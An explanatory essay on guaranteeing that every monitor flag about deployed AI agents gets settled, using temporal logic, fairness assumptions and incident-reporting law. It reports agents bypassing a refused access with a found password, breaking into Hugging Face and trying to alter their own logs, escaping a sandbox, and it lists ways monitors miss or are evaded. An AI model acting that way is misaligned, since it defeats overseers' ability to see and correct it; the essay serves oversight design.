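# Can every flag raised about a deployed AI agent be guaranteed an eventual response?

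## From a flag to a decision

Companies increasingly use automated monitors to watch the AI agents they run. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. A monitor, often another AI model, reads the record of the agent's work and flags whatever looks suspect. Some flags go to people, who judge whether the agent did something wrong and decide what should happen next. Because people read more slowly than agents act, these flags wait. The question is whether an operator can guarantee that every flag eventually gets a response, with no limit on how long that may take.

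A language model on its own only produces text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls the software around it the harness. The harness gives the model tools, runs the command the model chooses, returns the result and lets the model choose again. This loop can run for more than a day, as in the 25-hour run by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, cited in *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026). An agent's trajectory is the full record of one run, including the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning where the operator can see it. Zhu and Cai place monitoring in the harness, outside the model, so an operator can add or replace a monitor without retraining the agent.

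Operators still need monitors even if they test agents thoroughly before release or confine them, because both methods can miss failures. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that confinement stops only the failures somebody has predicted. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only once a model meets the full range of real use. Failures can also do more harm as agents take more direct action. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for acting directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, grew from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

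### One flag, stage by stage

The example throughout is a fictional company whose agents complete 40,000 runs a day, answering customers, repairing code and reconciling invoices. Its monitor flags 0.5% of the runs, once each, which makes 200 flags a day, or about one every seven minutes around the clock. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

One of the 200 starts with an **action**. At 16:00 on a Monday, an agent is trying to find out why a nightly sales report keeps failing. It asks for access to a customer database and is refused. It then finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and uses it to read the database. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that monitoring systems should treat this pattern, a refusal followed by another way in, as a red flag. He was speaking about an OpenAI agent that had got into an Australian government website.

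The harness writes the command and its result to a **log**. The later steps depend on the log, because a monitor that works from it can flag only what it contains. Full logs are expensive, and Srikumar and Nguyen add that the data often lies with several parties who don't share it. An agent that can edit its own log is a worse problem. In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express, roughly a fifth of those agents had tried to alter the logs of their actions.

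At 16:20 the **monitor** reads the trajectory and creates a flag on the action that used the password. The flag has its own identity and time of creation, because a promise about *every* flag makes no sense without them. Developers also use flags in bulk. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking them across the steps of a training run to help decide whether to continue or change the run. Someone may reasonably let the training continue because the rate of flags is falling, even though nobody has read a particular flag from last Tuesday.

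The next step is **automated filtering**. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes OpenAI's system. Lightweight classifiers first screen a great deal of activity by checking patterns inside the model, and they err on the side of false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code to examine the evidence. Only a small share of activity reaches this more resource-intensive step.

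With layers like these, an operator who wants to promise responses has to choose the layer at which a mark becomes a flag, and then stick to that choice. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and the first stage of the search passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. Promising to respond to each of those 9.2 million is different from promising to respond only to the findings that reach a person. At the example company, the monitor's mark counts as the flag. The filter may summarize and prioritize flags but may not close them, so all 200 flags a day go on to people.

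The password flag then enters the **queue**. How long it stays there depends on the number of reviewers and the order in which they take flags.

A **reviewer** opens the flag at 10:00 on Tuesday. She sees at once that the agent used a password nobody had given it, but she can't tell whether the team that owns the database objects. The agent had been told to fix the report, and some teams leave such passwords accessible for that purpose. Srikumar and Nguyen stress this difficulty in their example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. The person handling a flag there has to work out whether the agent's judgment was defensible or discriminatory, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts. So the reviewer writes to the database's owner and waits.

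At 15:00 the owner replies with a **decision**. She could dismiss the flag, pause the agent or take away some of its access. She could also escalate the flag, but that only moves it to somebody else's queue, and a flag can keep moving between queues without anyone making a decision about it. She chooses to have the password changed and the agent's access to that server withdrawn.

**Enforcement** puts the order into effect. The database team changes the password at 09:00 on Wednesday, and until then any agent that has read the configuration file can still get in. Well-built enforcement is much faster. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that stops research jobs by refusing them further model output, and *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) gives the longest delay between order and effect as 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes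 that the underlying process may keep running after the cut-off, so "stopped" means only that it gets nothing more from the model.

### Holding the action or reading the record afterwards

The monitor in this story read the trajectory twenty minutes after the agent had used the password. The company could instead have used a blocking monitor, which sees each proposed action before the harness runs it and holds any suspect action until someone clears it. The Indian Express describes a basic version from METR, an AI safety research organisation, in which one AI system reviews the action an agent proposes. If it judges the action potentially harmful, it pauses the run and sends the action to a person. Luo and Leon-Garcia build the same idea into an application's structure, as checkpoints where execution pauses until a human gives permission or further input.

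An after-the-fact monitor lets the agent continue and reads the log later, perhaps within seconds or overnight. Anthropic calls this "offline monitoring", and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports extending it to most of the internal agent use that stricter measures did not already cover.

Operators of fast agents have several reasons to prefer the after-the-fact kind, and the most obvious is delay. Suppose a run at the example company takes 60 actions and checking an action takes two seconds. Checking each action before it happens then adds two minutes to a run, or about 1,300 hours a day across 40,000 runs, even if the monitor clears every action by itself. An action that needs a person has to wait for one, so the agent with the broken sales report would have stood idle from Monday afternoon until Tuesday afternoon.

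False alarms make this worse. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) describe a prototype at Google DeepMind that reads coding agents' trajectories after the fact and escalates findings to people. Across a million tasks, most of the events it flagged involved no adversarial intent. Often the agent had misunderstood something or had been too eager to reach the user's goal. An overeager agent can still delete a customer's data, as a hostile one can, which weakens this as evidence against blocking. But it does suggest that halting the agent at every flag would interrupt a lot of work that a quick correction would have put right.

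A late reader also sees more than a monitor that judges one proposed action at a time. Arora's list of what current systems tend to miss includes slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic at any one moment, and coordination that is visible only across a group of agents. Such a monitor would struggle to catch either.

Cost used to be another strong argument, but it has weakened. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's real-time classifiers, which check model outputs for policy violations, at first added more than 20% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic later cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and the expensive analysis only on the small share that the light check picks out.

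A response may still come too late to help. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Shah and Flynn therefore accept delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions but want high-risk ones, such as a major cyber attack, blocked before execution.

The after-the-fact design also makes it easier than the blocking design for a flag to wait forever without anyone noticing. When a blocking monitor holds an action and nobody responds, the agent's work stops and sooner or later somebody complains. An after-the-fact flag doesn't interrupt the work, so the only sign of neglect is an entry in a queue that people may have stopped reading.

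### Four meanings of "acted on"

Whether every flag will be acted on depends a good deal on what "acted on" means. The phrase has at least four readings, and the password flag satisfied them at very different times.

| Meaning of "acted on" | When it became true of the password flag | What could keep it from ever becoming true |
|---|---|---|
| Software closed the flag | Monday 16:21, if the company had let its filter close flags | The filter crashes or never receives the flag |
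| A person read it | Tuesday 10:00 | Reviewers always take other flags first |
| A person decided it | Tuesday 15:00 | The owner never replies, or each team escalates to the next |
| An intervention took effect | Wednesday 09:00 | The order goes astray, or nobody carries it out |

Under the first interpretation, the guarantee is easy to make. The company could write a script that closes every flag older than thirty days, and then truthfully promise to close every flag by a deadline without employing a single reviewer. Promising that someone will read each flag is harder because it takes people's time, but a reviewer who opens each flag for one second would technically keep that promise. A promise of decisions depends on colleagues who answer questions, and a promise of interventions depends on machinery that the reviewer doesn't control.

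A real case showed a similar gap between reviewing a flag and acting on it. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolated environment and used it to query an outside chatbot. *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, an article on the Spanish-language technology news site Diario TI, reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not happen. There was confusion about whether the run should stop at all, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. The response was excellent if reading the alert counts as action, but slow if only an effective intervention counts, and that intervention depended on somebody persisting after the automatic stop had failed.

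A response can meet one of the four readings without meeting the ones before it. Control Room accepts orders to stop a job directly from a monitoring system, so an intervention can take effect before any person has read the flag. An intervention can also come before the verdict. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The pause protects against harm while they investigate, but someone still has to reach a verdict on the flag.

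Demanding an intervention for every flag wouldn't be sensible either, because many flags are false alarms, and the right response to a false alarm is to leave the agent alone. An operator can sensibly promise that each flag will be *settled*, meaning that a decision on it, which may be to do nothing, has been made and has taken effect. At the example company only a reviewer may decide, so the thirty-day script wouldn't settle any flags. A dismissed flag is settled once the reviewer records the dismissal or, in a blocking design, once the held action is free to run. The password flag was settled on Wednesday at 09:00. If the database team had lost the reviewer's order, the flag would still be unsettled, even though she had made her decision.

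### Behaviour that no flag covers

This guarantee covers only the flags a monitor raises, not anything it misses. Shah and Flynn name three measures for a monitoring system: coverage, the fraction of traffic monitored; recall, the fraction of misaligned behaviour caught; and time-to-response. Guaranteeing that every flag is eventually settled affects only time-to-response, and only by ruling out an infinite wait. The example company could settle all 200 of its flags every day and still know nothing about the other 39,800 runs except that its monitor hadn't flagged them.

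Gaps in coverage have mattered in practice. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the July break-in at Hugging Face began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour. Those monitors could not raise any flags there, so guaranteeing a response to every flag would not have helped at that point. Anthropic had a smaller gap of the same sort. An earlier search of its transcripts for incidents missed a set in which agents had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR and found a fourth incident in it, dating from January.

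The promise that every flag will get a decision does not cover several of the ways a per-action monitor can fail that METR lists, as reported by The Indian Express. An action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or evade detection, and in each case there is no flag to settle. A human reviewer may also clear a harmful action by mistake. That flag still counts as settled, because the promise doesn't require the decision to be correct.

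The limit also lets an operator keep the promise easily by flagging fewer runs. The example company could raise the monitor's threshold until it flags 20 runs a day instead of 200, and the queue would be empty by midday. The company would keep its promise even if the monitor never flagged anything.

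## What the promise of eventual action says

The promise that every flag will be settled fits on one line of temporal logic:

For each flag i: `G(flag_i → F settled_i)`

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with a few extra symbols for time. The version used here, linear temporal logic (LTL), goes back to Amir Pnueli's work in 1977. It treats a system's history as an infinite sequence of states, each of which is here a snapshot of the whole pipeline, including the agents' runs, the queue, the reviewers' decisions and the orders in force. The symbols mean the following.

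- `flag_i` is true in the state where the monitor creates flag number i, and false in every other state.
- `settled_i` becomes true when a decision on flag i has taken effect, and it stays true from then on. If somebody reopens the case, that counts as a new flag with its own number.
- `→` means "if … then".
- `F` means "now or in some later state". Some authors write it ◇.
- `G` means "in every state". Some authors write it □.

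In words: whenever the monitor raises flag i, there is a moment, then or later, at which flag i is settled.

Suppose the password flag was number 118. The monitor raised it on Monday at 16:20, and the database team settled it by changing the password on Wednesday at 09:00. So `F settled_118` was already true on Monday at 16:20, although nobody could have known it then. In every other state `flag_118` is false, and logicians count an "if … then" with a false condition as true, so the whole formula is true. It would still be true if the team had changed the password a century later.

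"For each flag i" is outside the formula because LTL uses a fixed, finite list of basic statements, while a monitor can keep raising flags forever. The company is therefore promising that a separate formula holds for each of an unlimited number of flags.

### Safety and liveness

The distinction that matters most for this promise is between safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Lamport (1977) drew it in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, where he found that proving that programs work when several processes run at once required a different kind of proof for each.

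One of Lamport's examples looks a lot like a review queue. A producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. Lamport proves that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one, which is a safety property. But the property also holds if the consumer never takes anything, because the producer fills the buffer and then waits. Likewise, a review team could satisfy this kind of property without ever opening its queue.

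In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define the two ideas precisely. They treat a property as the set of infinite histories that satisfy it.

A property is a **safety property** if every history that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation could make satisfy the property. One example is first come, first served. If a reviewer settles flag 120 while flag 118 is still waiting, she has broken that rule, and nothing she does later can change that.

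Alpern and Schneider call a property a **liveness property** if every finite beginning of an execution can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

The promise about flags passes the test for liveness, and the proof is short.

1. Take any finite log of the pipeline. It has finitely many entries, so it contains finitely many open flags. Call their number k.
2. Continue the history by letting a reviewer take one open flag, decide it and have the decision carried out. Repeat this k times.
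3. After that, let the monitor raise no more flags and let everything stay as it is forever.
4. Every flag in the combined history is now settled, so the history satisfies the promise. The log could have been any log, so every log has such a continuation.

The proof holds whether k is 5 or 5 million, and whether the oldest flag has waited an hour or thirty years. It doesn't require monitors to stop raising flags. Suppose 200 new flags arrive each day and the reviewers settle 200 a day, oldest first. The backlog never shrinks, but every flag in it eventually gets a decision. The definition requires only that a good continuation exist, even if it is unlikely.

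### What an auditor can conclude from a log

Suppose an auditor visits the company after three years and finds the password flag still open. She may think badly of the company, but she can't prove from the log that it has broken its promise, because a reviewer might still settle the flag. If she finds no open flags, she can't certify that the company will keep its promise either, because the monitor might later raise a flag that nobody ever settles.

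Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give a precise form to her difficulty. They study programs that check a running system against a formula. (They call these programs monitors; "checker" avoids confusion with the monitors that read trajectories.) A checker gives one of three verdicts on a finite log:

- true, if every continuation of the log satisfies the formula;
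- false, if no continuation does;
- inconclusive, if some do and some don't.

The only correct verdict a checker can give on the promise that every flag will eventually be settled is "inconclusive", whatever the log contains and however long the checker runs.

The auditor could have known this before she started. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) uses a definition from Pnueli and Zaks under which a property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would give a definite verdict. A log is called "ugly" when no finite continuation would give one. Every log is ugly for this promise, including the empty one, so the promise is not monitorable. Bauer's own example of an unmonitorable property is that every request is eventually answered.

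The promise is a little easier to check for a single flag. Once flag 118 is settled, it stays settled, so the log proves that the company kept its promise about that flag. However long a flag stays open, though, nobody can prove that the company broke its promise, because it could still settle the flag later.

The auditor can still check part of the company's promise, because the full promise includes more than the formula. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The example company also promises that only a reviewer may decide a flag, which is a safety property. If a script closes a flag, the log contains the breach and no later event removes it. So the auditor can tell from the log whether this rule has been broken, but not whether the open flags will wait forever.

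She can also learn more if she knows the pipeline's rules as well as its log. Lamport's *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025) describes a faulty algorithm in which two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. Each process announces that it wants a turn, then waits for as long as the other's announcement stands. If both announce before either checks, both wait forever. A review pipeline could get stuck in the same way if the reviewer won't decide the password flag until the database's owner replies, and the owner's team has a rule against replying until the reviewer has decided. The log alone doesn't rule out one of them giving in, but if nobody may break the rules, no permitted continuation settles the flag.

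Lamport calls the absence of such dead ends machine closure, meaning that every finite history that obeys the system's rules can be continued so that it satisfies both the rules and the liveness property. An auditor can check the design for dead ends before any flag reaches one.

No log can show that a promise of eventual action was broken, but Lamport considers such promises useful anyway: "In theory, liveness is useless; but in practice it's useful." A program that is bound to finish might still take a billion years, but one that never finishes won't finish in time, and proving that a program eventually finishes is usually easier than proving that it finishes by a given date. The proof also makes people work out what has to happen along the way, which helps them judge how long it will take.

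The auditor therefore needs to ask the company for an argument about its design as well as for its logs. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of liveness rest on a well-foundedness argument, which in simple cases means finding a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever. If the reviewers take the oldest flag first, the number of flags ahead of number 118 is such a quantity. It never rises, it drops by one each time they settle an earlier flag, and when it reaches zero, number 118 is next. The argument works only if the reviewers never stop settling flags. This is a fairness assumption, and the auditor can ask why anyone should believe it.

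### Two weaker promises that look the same

It's easy to write down a promise that resembles this one and allows flags to wait forever, or nearly so.

The easiest mistake is to leave out the index i and write `G(flag → F settled)`, where `flag` is true whenever the monitor raises any flag and `settled` is true whenever a reviewer settles any flag. Suppose the example company's reviewers settle only the newest flag each evening and never open the other 199. Each flag raised during the day is still followed by a settlement that evening, so the formula is true, even though 72,635 flags are unsettled by the end of the first year.

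Alpern and Schneider's general "leads-to" pattern requires that any event of one type eventually be followed by an event of another type. It works for flags only if the settling of each flag, such as flag 118, is its own type of event. Otherwise, settling one flag could satisfy the requirement for another. The same mistake is easy to make outside logic. A company that reports "our reviewers settled flags on every working day this year" hasn't told its customers whether any particular flag was settled.

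The other mistake concerns the length of the wait. Compare these two promises:

- for each flag there is some number of days within which it is settled;
- there is some number of days within which every flag is settled.

The order of the words matters. Suppose the first flag waits one day, the second waits two days, and the nth waits n days. Every wait is finite, so the company keeps the first promise. But no single limit covers all the flags, because some later flag's wait will exceed any proposed limit. At 200 flags a day, the last flag of the first year is number 73,000, which waits 73,000 days, or 200 years. Any queue that keeps growing produces steadily longer waits.

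*From Liveness to Promptness* (Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, 2007) addresses this gap by adding an operator to LTL that means "eventually, and promptly". A system satisfies a formula with this operator only if a single limit covers every wait in every possible history of the system. The formula does not specify the limit.

Promptness, the promise that some fixed limit covers every wait, is better for the people affected by an agent, but an auditor still can't refute it from a log. Suppose the longest wait she finds is 400 days, for a flag that is still open. The company could settle every open flag tomorrow and every later flag within a day, and then a limit of 401 days would cover them all. However long a wait she finds, the company can reply that the limit is longer, unless it has already named one.

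### When the deployment ends with flags open

The formula is about infinite histories, but companies can end projects. Alpern and Schneider treat a run that stops as if its final state repeated forever. If the example company shuts down the agents and the review team with twelve flags open, those flags stay open forever, and the company has broken its promise for each one.

The breach follows from the log together with the fact that nobody will ever work on these flags again. The auditor has to learn that fact from somewhere else, such as a company announcement, because a log that stops when the pipeline ends for good can be identical to one that stops because she copied it at that moment. This is consistent with the result that no log can prove a breach by itself.

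The promise therefore has to cover the history of the review pipeline, which can outlast the agents. The agent with the broken sales report, for example, may have finished on Monday evening, well before anyone opened its flag. Switching off the agents even helps, because no new flags arrive and the reviewers have a finite backlog to work through. A company that wants to keep its promise can keep the pipeline open until that backlog is cleared, or it can pass the open flags, with their numbers, to whoever takes over.

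A promise that every flag will be settled *or the deployment will end* is almost worthless, though a lawyer might prefer it. Every deployment ends at some point, so the company would keep the promise even if it settled no flags.

### Adding a deadline

An operator who names a limit makes a different kind of promise, called bounded response:

For each flag i: `G(flag_i → F≤48h settled_i)`

The new symbol means "now or within the next 48 hours". Engineers use this form often enough that it has a standard template, *Bounded Response*. The template's example requires a machine to inform its user within 11 time units of detecting a malfunction.

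With a limit of 48 hours, the company kept its promise about the password flag, which took 40 hours and 40 minutes to settle. With a limit of 24 hours, it would have broken the promise on Tuesday at 16:20. Nothing that happened afterwards could have repaired the breach, so bounded response meets the definition of a safety property. An auditor can prove that the company missed the limit using only the times at which the monitor raised the flag and the flag was settled, though she still can't prove that the company will meet the limit for every future flag.

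Henzinger (1992) notes in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that bounded response has many of the characteristics of safety, but only if time moves forward. Without that condition, a system could in theory take infinitely many steps, each in half the time of the step before, and never reach the deadline. Real clocks don't behave like that, but a similar problem arises in practice if the pipeline writes to its log only when somebody does something. If everybody stops work, the log has no entry later than the deadline, so a checker needs its own clock to report the breach.

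With such a clock, the checking can be automatic. Bauer and colleagues extend their three verdicts to a timed version of LTL, and their checkers report a violation as soon as the record is enough to establish it. A company can also enforce a deadline by stopping the agent when the time runs out.

Companies have an obvious motive to promise an eventual response rather than set a deadline, because they can fail to meet a deadline. An operator who promises a response within 48 hours needs enough reviewers for the worst week of the year, even if a faulty update makes the monitor flag ten times as many runs that week.

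### Deadlines in law

Some laws already require bounded response from AI companies, though to incidents rather than flags. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

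| Law and kind of incident | Latest time for the report | The clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73, serious incidents in general | 15 days | the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| Article 73, a death | 10 days | the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| Article 73, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident |
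| SB 53, critical safety incidents in general | 15 days | the developer discovers the incident |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury (to a suitable authority, such as the police) | 24 hours | the developer discovers the risk |

The European deadlines will probably not matter in practice for some time. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from most of those duties, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it has little to apply to until then.

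Even after those dates, Article 73 won't cover many agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common kinds of agent by the rules that apply to them. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. Agents that answer customers or process invoices are high-risk only in special cases, such as when they help decide who gets credit, and coding agents are not on the high-risk list as such. The example company's agents don't screen applicants, so hardly any of its flags could lead to a report under Article 73. SB 53 is narrower still, since it covers only a short list of grave events.

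The last column of the table matters more for the question of eventual action. Both laws start the clock when the company learns of the incident, and a monitor may have flagged the behaviour long before. In the notation above, the legal duty has roughly this form:

For each incident i: `G(aware_i → F≤15d reported_i)`

If nobody ever opens the flag, `aware_i` may never become true, and the company satisfies the formula without reporting anything. A regulator could argue that a company is aware, or should have been aware, of whatever its own monitor has flagged, but the deadlines don't settle that argument. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts appears to run from the alert, which would avoid the problem.

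Under the two laws, the total time from flag to report is the wait until a person understands the flag plus at most 15 days. The laws limit only the second part, so a company could meet every legal deadline while its most serious flag stayed unread.

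## The fairness assumptions behind the promise

A company can't prove from its logs that it will settle every flag, but it can argue for that conclusion from the design of its pipeline. The argument depends on five assumptions.

- **Delivery:** every flag the monitor raises reaches the queue.
- **Retention:** a flag stays on the queue until there is a decision on it, and then it leaves. While a reviewer works on a flag, it remains on the queue, marked as taken.
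- **Selection:** as long as reviewers go on taking flags, they don't pass over any waiting flag forever.
- **Reviewer progress:** whenever flags are waiting, a reviewer eventually takes one, and she eventually gets a decision on every flag she takes.
- **Effect:** somebody, or some piece of software, eventually carries out every decision.

The promise follows in a few steps, here for flag 118, the one about the password.

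1. The monitor raises flag 118. By delivery, the flag reaches the queue.
2. Suppose no reviewer ever takes it. By retention it is still waiting at every later moment, so the queue is never empty, and by reviewer progress the reviewers go on taking flags forever. They would then be passing over flag 118 forever, which selection rules out. So a reviewer does take it.
3. By reviewer progress, she gets a decision on it.
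4. By effect, somebody carries the decision out, and flag 118 is settled.
5. Nothing in these steps depends on the number 118, so the same argument works for every flag.

In the example, a reviewer picked up the flag 17 hours and 40 minutes after the monitor raised it, the decision took another 5 hours, and changing the password took 18 more. The assumptions make each of these waits finite, so the total is finite too, but they don't set an upper limit on how long any wait can be.

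A proof like this gives what van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, call a conditional guarantee. The proof shows that the design has no flaw apart from its reliance on the assumptions. If any of them fails, the company has no guarantee.

### A run against each assumption

The company needs all five assumptions, because any four of them can hold in a run of the pipeline where nobody ever settles flag 118.

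Without the delivery assumption, the monitor could send flag 118 just as the network connection drops and never resend it. The reviewers could then settle everything in their queue every day, forever, and their records would show no unanswered flags because flag 118 never reached them.

Without retention, a flag can arrive and then be lost. Flag 118 quotes a password, and the night it arrives, the company moves its queue to new software that rejects any imported entry containing a password. Selection still holds, because the reviewers can't pass over a flag that is no longer on the queue.

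A run in which one flag is never selected requires only that a single reviewer always take the newest flag. Suppose she is busy with number 117 when number 118 arrives. By the time she finishes, number 119 has arrived, so she takes that, and by the time she finishes number 119, number 120 is there. If this goes on, she settles every flag except number 118, and the queue never holds more than two waiting flags. Computer scientists call this starvation, and it can happen while the company's average response time looks excellent.

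Without reviewer progress, the reviewer waits forever on flag 118. She writes to the database's owner, who has left the company, and won't decide without an answer. If she is the only reviewer, every later flag waits too, whereas a lost message or a lost order harms only its own flag.

Without the assumption that decisions take effect, the decision to change the password could go to the mailbox of a team that no longer exists. Flag 118 would leave the queue because the records show a decision, but the old password would still work.

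An auditor who searched the queue for very old entries would find only two of these failures, the starved flag and the stuck reviewer. In the other three runs, the queue would look normal. To find those failures, she would have to compare the monitor's own list of flags with the queue, and the recorded decisions with the state of the company's systems.

### Progress and justness

Computer scientists have studied fairness assumptions since about 1980. They rank these assumptions by strength, where a stronger assumption rules out more runs of a system. A proof that uses a weaker assumption is better because less has to be true for its conclusion to hold.

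The weakest assumption in common use is **progress**, meaning that a system that can take a step eventually takes one. Van Glabbeek and Höfner illustrate it with a two-line program that sets x to 1 and then sets y to 3. We can conclude that y will become 3 only if we assume that the program won't stop after the first line for no reason. Without progress, no interesting liveness property of any system follows.

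Progress rules out a run in which the whole system stops forever while a flag is waiting and a reviewer is free. It rules out little else, because a step by any part of the system counts as progress. If the monitor keeps raising flags while every reviewer sits idle, the pipeline is still making progress.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner propose **justness** to close this gap. It is the assumption that if a step is possible, at least one of the parts of the system needed for it eventually does something. In their example, Alice and Bob in London telephone each other over and over, while Cateline in Paris is about to eat a croissant. Progress doesn't guarantee that she eats it, even though nothing in London can stop her, because the calls count as progress. Justness does guarantee it, because eating the croissant involves only Cateline and she has nothing else to do.

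At the example company, changing the password involves only the database team. If the team has no other work, justness guarantees that it changes the password, however busy the monitor is. If the team does have other work, justness guarantees only that it does something, and it could choose another job over the password change every time. The assumption of effect is therefore easier to defend for a dedicated enforcement system than for a team with many other duties.

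Some steps also need a person outside the system to take part. Van Glabbeek and Höfner call these blocking steps. Neither progress nor justness guarantees that they happen, because the outsider may never take part. The database owner's reply is a blocking step if the company counts only its review team as the pipeline. To justify assuming reviewer progress, the company must either make an assumption about the owner as well or give the reviewer a decision she can make alone, such as withdrawing the agent's access if no answer has come within a day.

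Van Glabbeek later argued in *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019) that liveness proofs should not rely on fairness assumptions. He would always assume progress, and he thinks anyone who does so has good reason to assume justness too.

### Weak and strong fairness at the review desk

Selection is harder to derive from progress or justness, because a reviewer repeatedly chooses one flag and leaves the others waiting. Fairness assumptions are about repeated choices like this. Two of them matter here, and both can be written in the notation for the promise. Let `can_i` be true whenever a reviewer could take flag i, and let `take_i` be true when a reviewer takes it.

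- **Weak fairness:** `G(G can_i → F take_i)`. If, from some moment on, a reviewer could take flag i at any time, then a reviewer eventually takes it.
- **Strong fairness:** `G(G F can_i → F take_i)`. If moments when a reviewer could take flag i keep recurring without end, then a reviewer eventually takes it.

The only difference is the extra `F`, which changes the condition from the opportunity always being there (`G can_i`) to it always coming back, however often it goes away (`G F can_i`).

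The run with the newest-first reviewer shows why the difference matters. She can take a flag only when she is free.

| Monday | The reviewer | Flags waiting | Could she take number 118? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:20 | is working on number 117 | 118 | No |
| 16:28 | has finished number 117 | 118, 119 | Yes |
| 16:29 | has taken number 119 | 118 | No |
| 16:35 | has finished number 119 | 118, 120 | Yes |
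| 16:36 | has taken number 120 | 118 | No |

The last column alternates forever. Weak fairness would apply only if the column stayed at "yes", so this run satisfies weak fairness even though flag 118 never gets a response. Strong fairness rules the run out because it applies whenever "yes" keeps coming back.

Even with strong fairness, the promise depends on reviewer progress. If the reviewer never finishes flag 117, the last column stays "no" forever, and she can leave flag 118 waiting without violating strong fairness.

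Van Glabbeek and Höfner reach the same result with the example of a clerk who serves customers at three windows, one customer at a time. If she serves only window 1, she still satisfies all the usual forms of weak fairness, because she cannot serve anyone at windows 2 and 3 while she is busy.

The result also depends on how detailed the company's diagram of the desk is. If "handle a flag" is a single instantaneous step, the reviewer is free in every state. She could always take flag 118, so weak fairness would be enough. Splitting the step into taking a flag and finishing it removes the guarantee, even though the desk itself hasn't changed. Van Glabbeek and Höfner count this against weak fairness in general. An auditor reading a proof that assumes weak fairness should check that the diagram includes states in which reviewers are busy with a flag.

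Strong fairness demands more than a review desk needs. Suppose the clerk goes round the windows in turn, and the customers at window 3 tire of waiting and go home, but return every day. With bad luck, they always arrive just after she has started at window 1 and leave just before she finishes at window 2. If she is free at some moment during each visit, the opportunity to serve them keeps recurring, yet her rota never brings her to them. So taking turns violates strong fairness, though most managers would consider it fair enough. Van Glabbeek and Höfner suggest an intermediate assumption, strong weak fairness, which protects only a customer who stays at the window, and only if the clerk keeps becoming free to serve that customer.

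Retention keeps flags on the example company's queue, so the intermediate assumption is enough. The company could divide its flags into customer service, coding and invoices and take one from each in turn, as long as reviewers also take the flags within each category in a fair order. The intermediate assumption might not be enough if the monitor recalculated suspicion scores every hour, withdrawing flag 118 whenever its score fell and restoring it whenever the score rose, because the flag could then be absent each time its category's turn came.

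It can make sense to assume strong fairness for every flag, even when the monitor can raise flags without end. In *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, Lamport (2000) counts a condition as fairness only if it is machine closed with the system's rules, which means that it leaves no dead ends. Strong fairness passes this test even for an endless numbered list of actions, provided that the rules allow each action. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove a similar result by constructing a fair run. They put tasks on a list that works like a priority queue, with only finitely many tasks ahead of any given one, and always carry out the first task that is currently possible.

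### Taking the oldest flag first

The company can keep a similar list at its desk and no longer assume strong fairness. If reviewers always take the oldest waiting flag, the number of flags ahead of number 118 can only fall, so reviewers eventually reach it.

This argument still depends on the reviewers continuing to work, but no longer on their choosing fairly, because the rule requires them to take the oldest flag. Weak fairness applied to the single action "take the oldest flag" is enough to ensure that a free reviewer eventually acts, because once she is free and a flag is waiting, that action stays available to her until somebody takes it.

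Justness would be a still weaker assumption, but it may not be enough, depending on the software. Taking a flag involves both the reviewer and the queue. If the queue locks whenever a new flag arrives, an endless stream of arrivals could keep the reviewer from ever taking one without violating justness, because the queue would always be busy with new arrivals. Van Glabbeek and Höfner raise the same difficulty for two programs that write to the same memory. The company can avoid it by letting reviewers take flags while new ones arrive.

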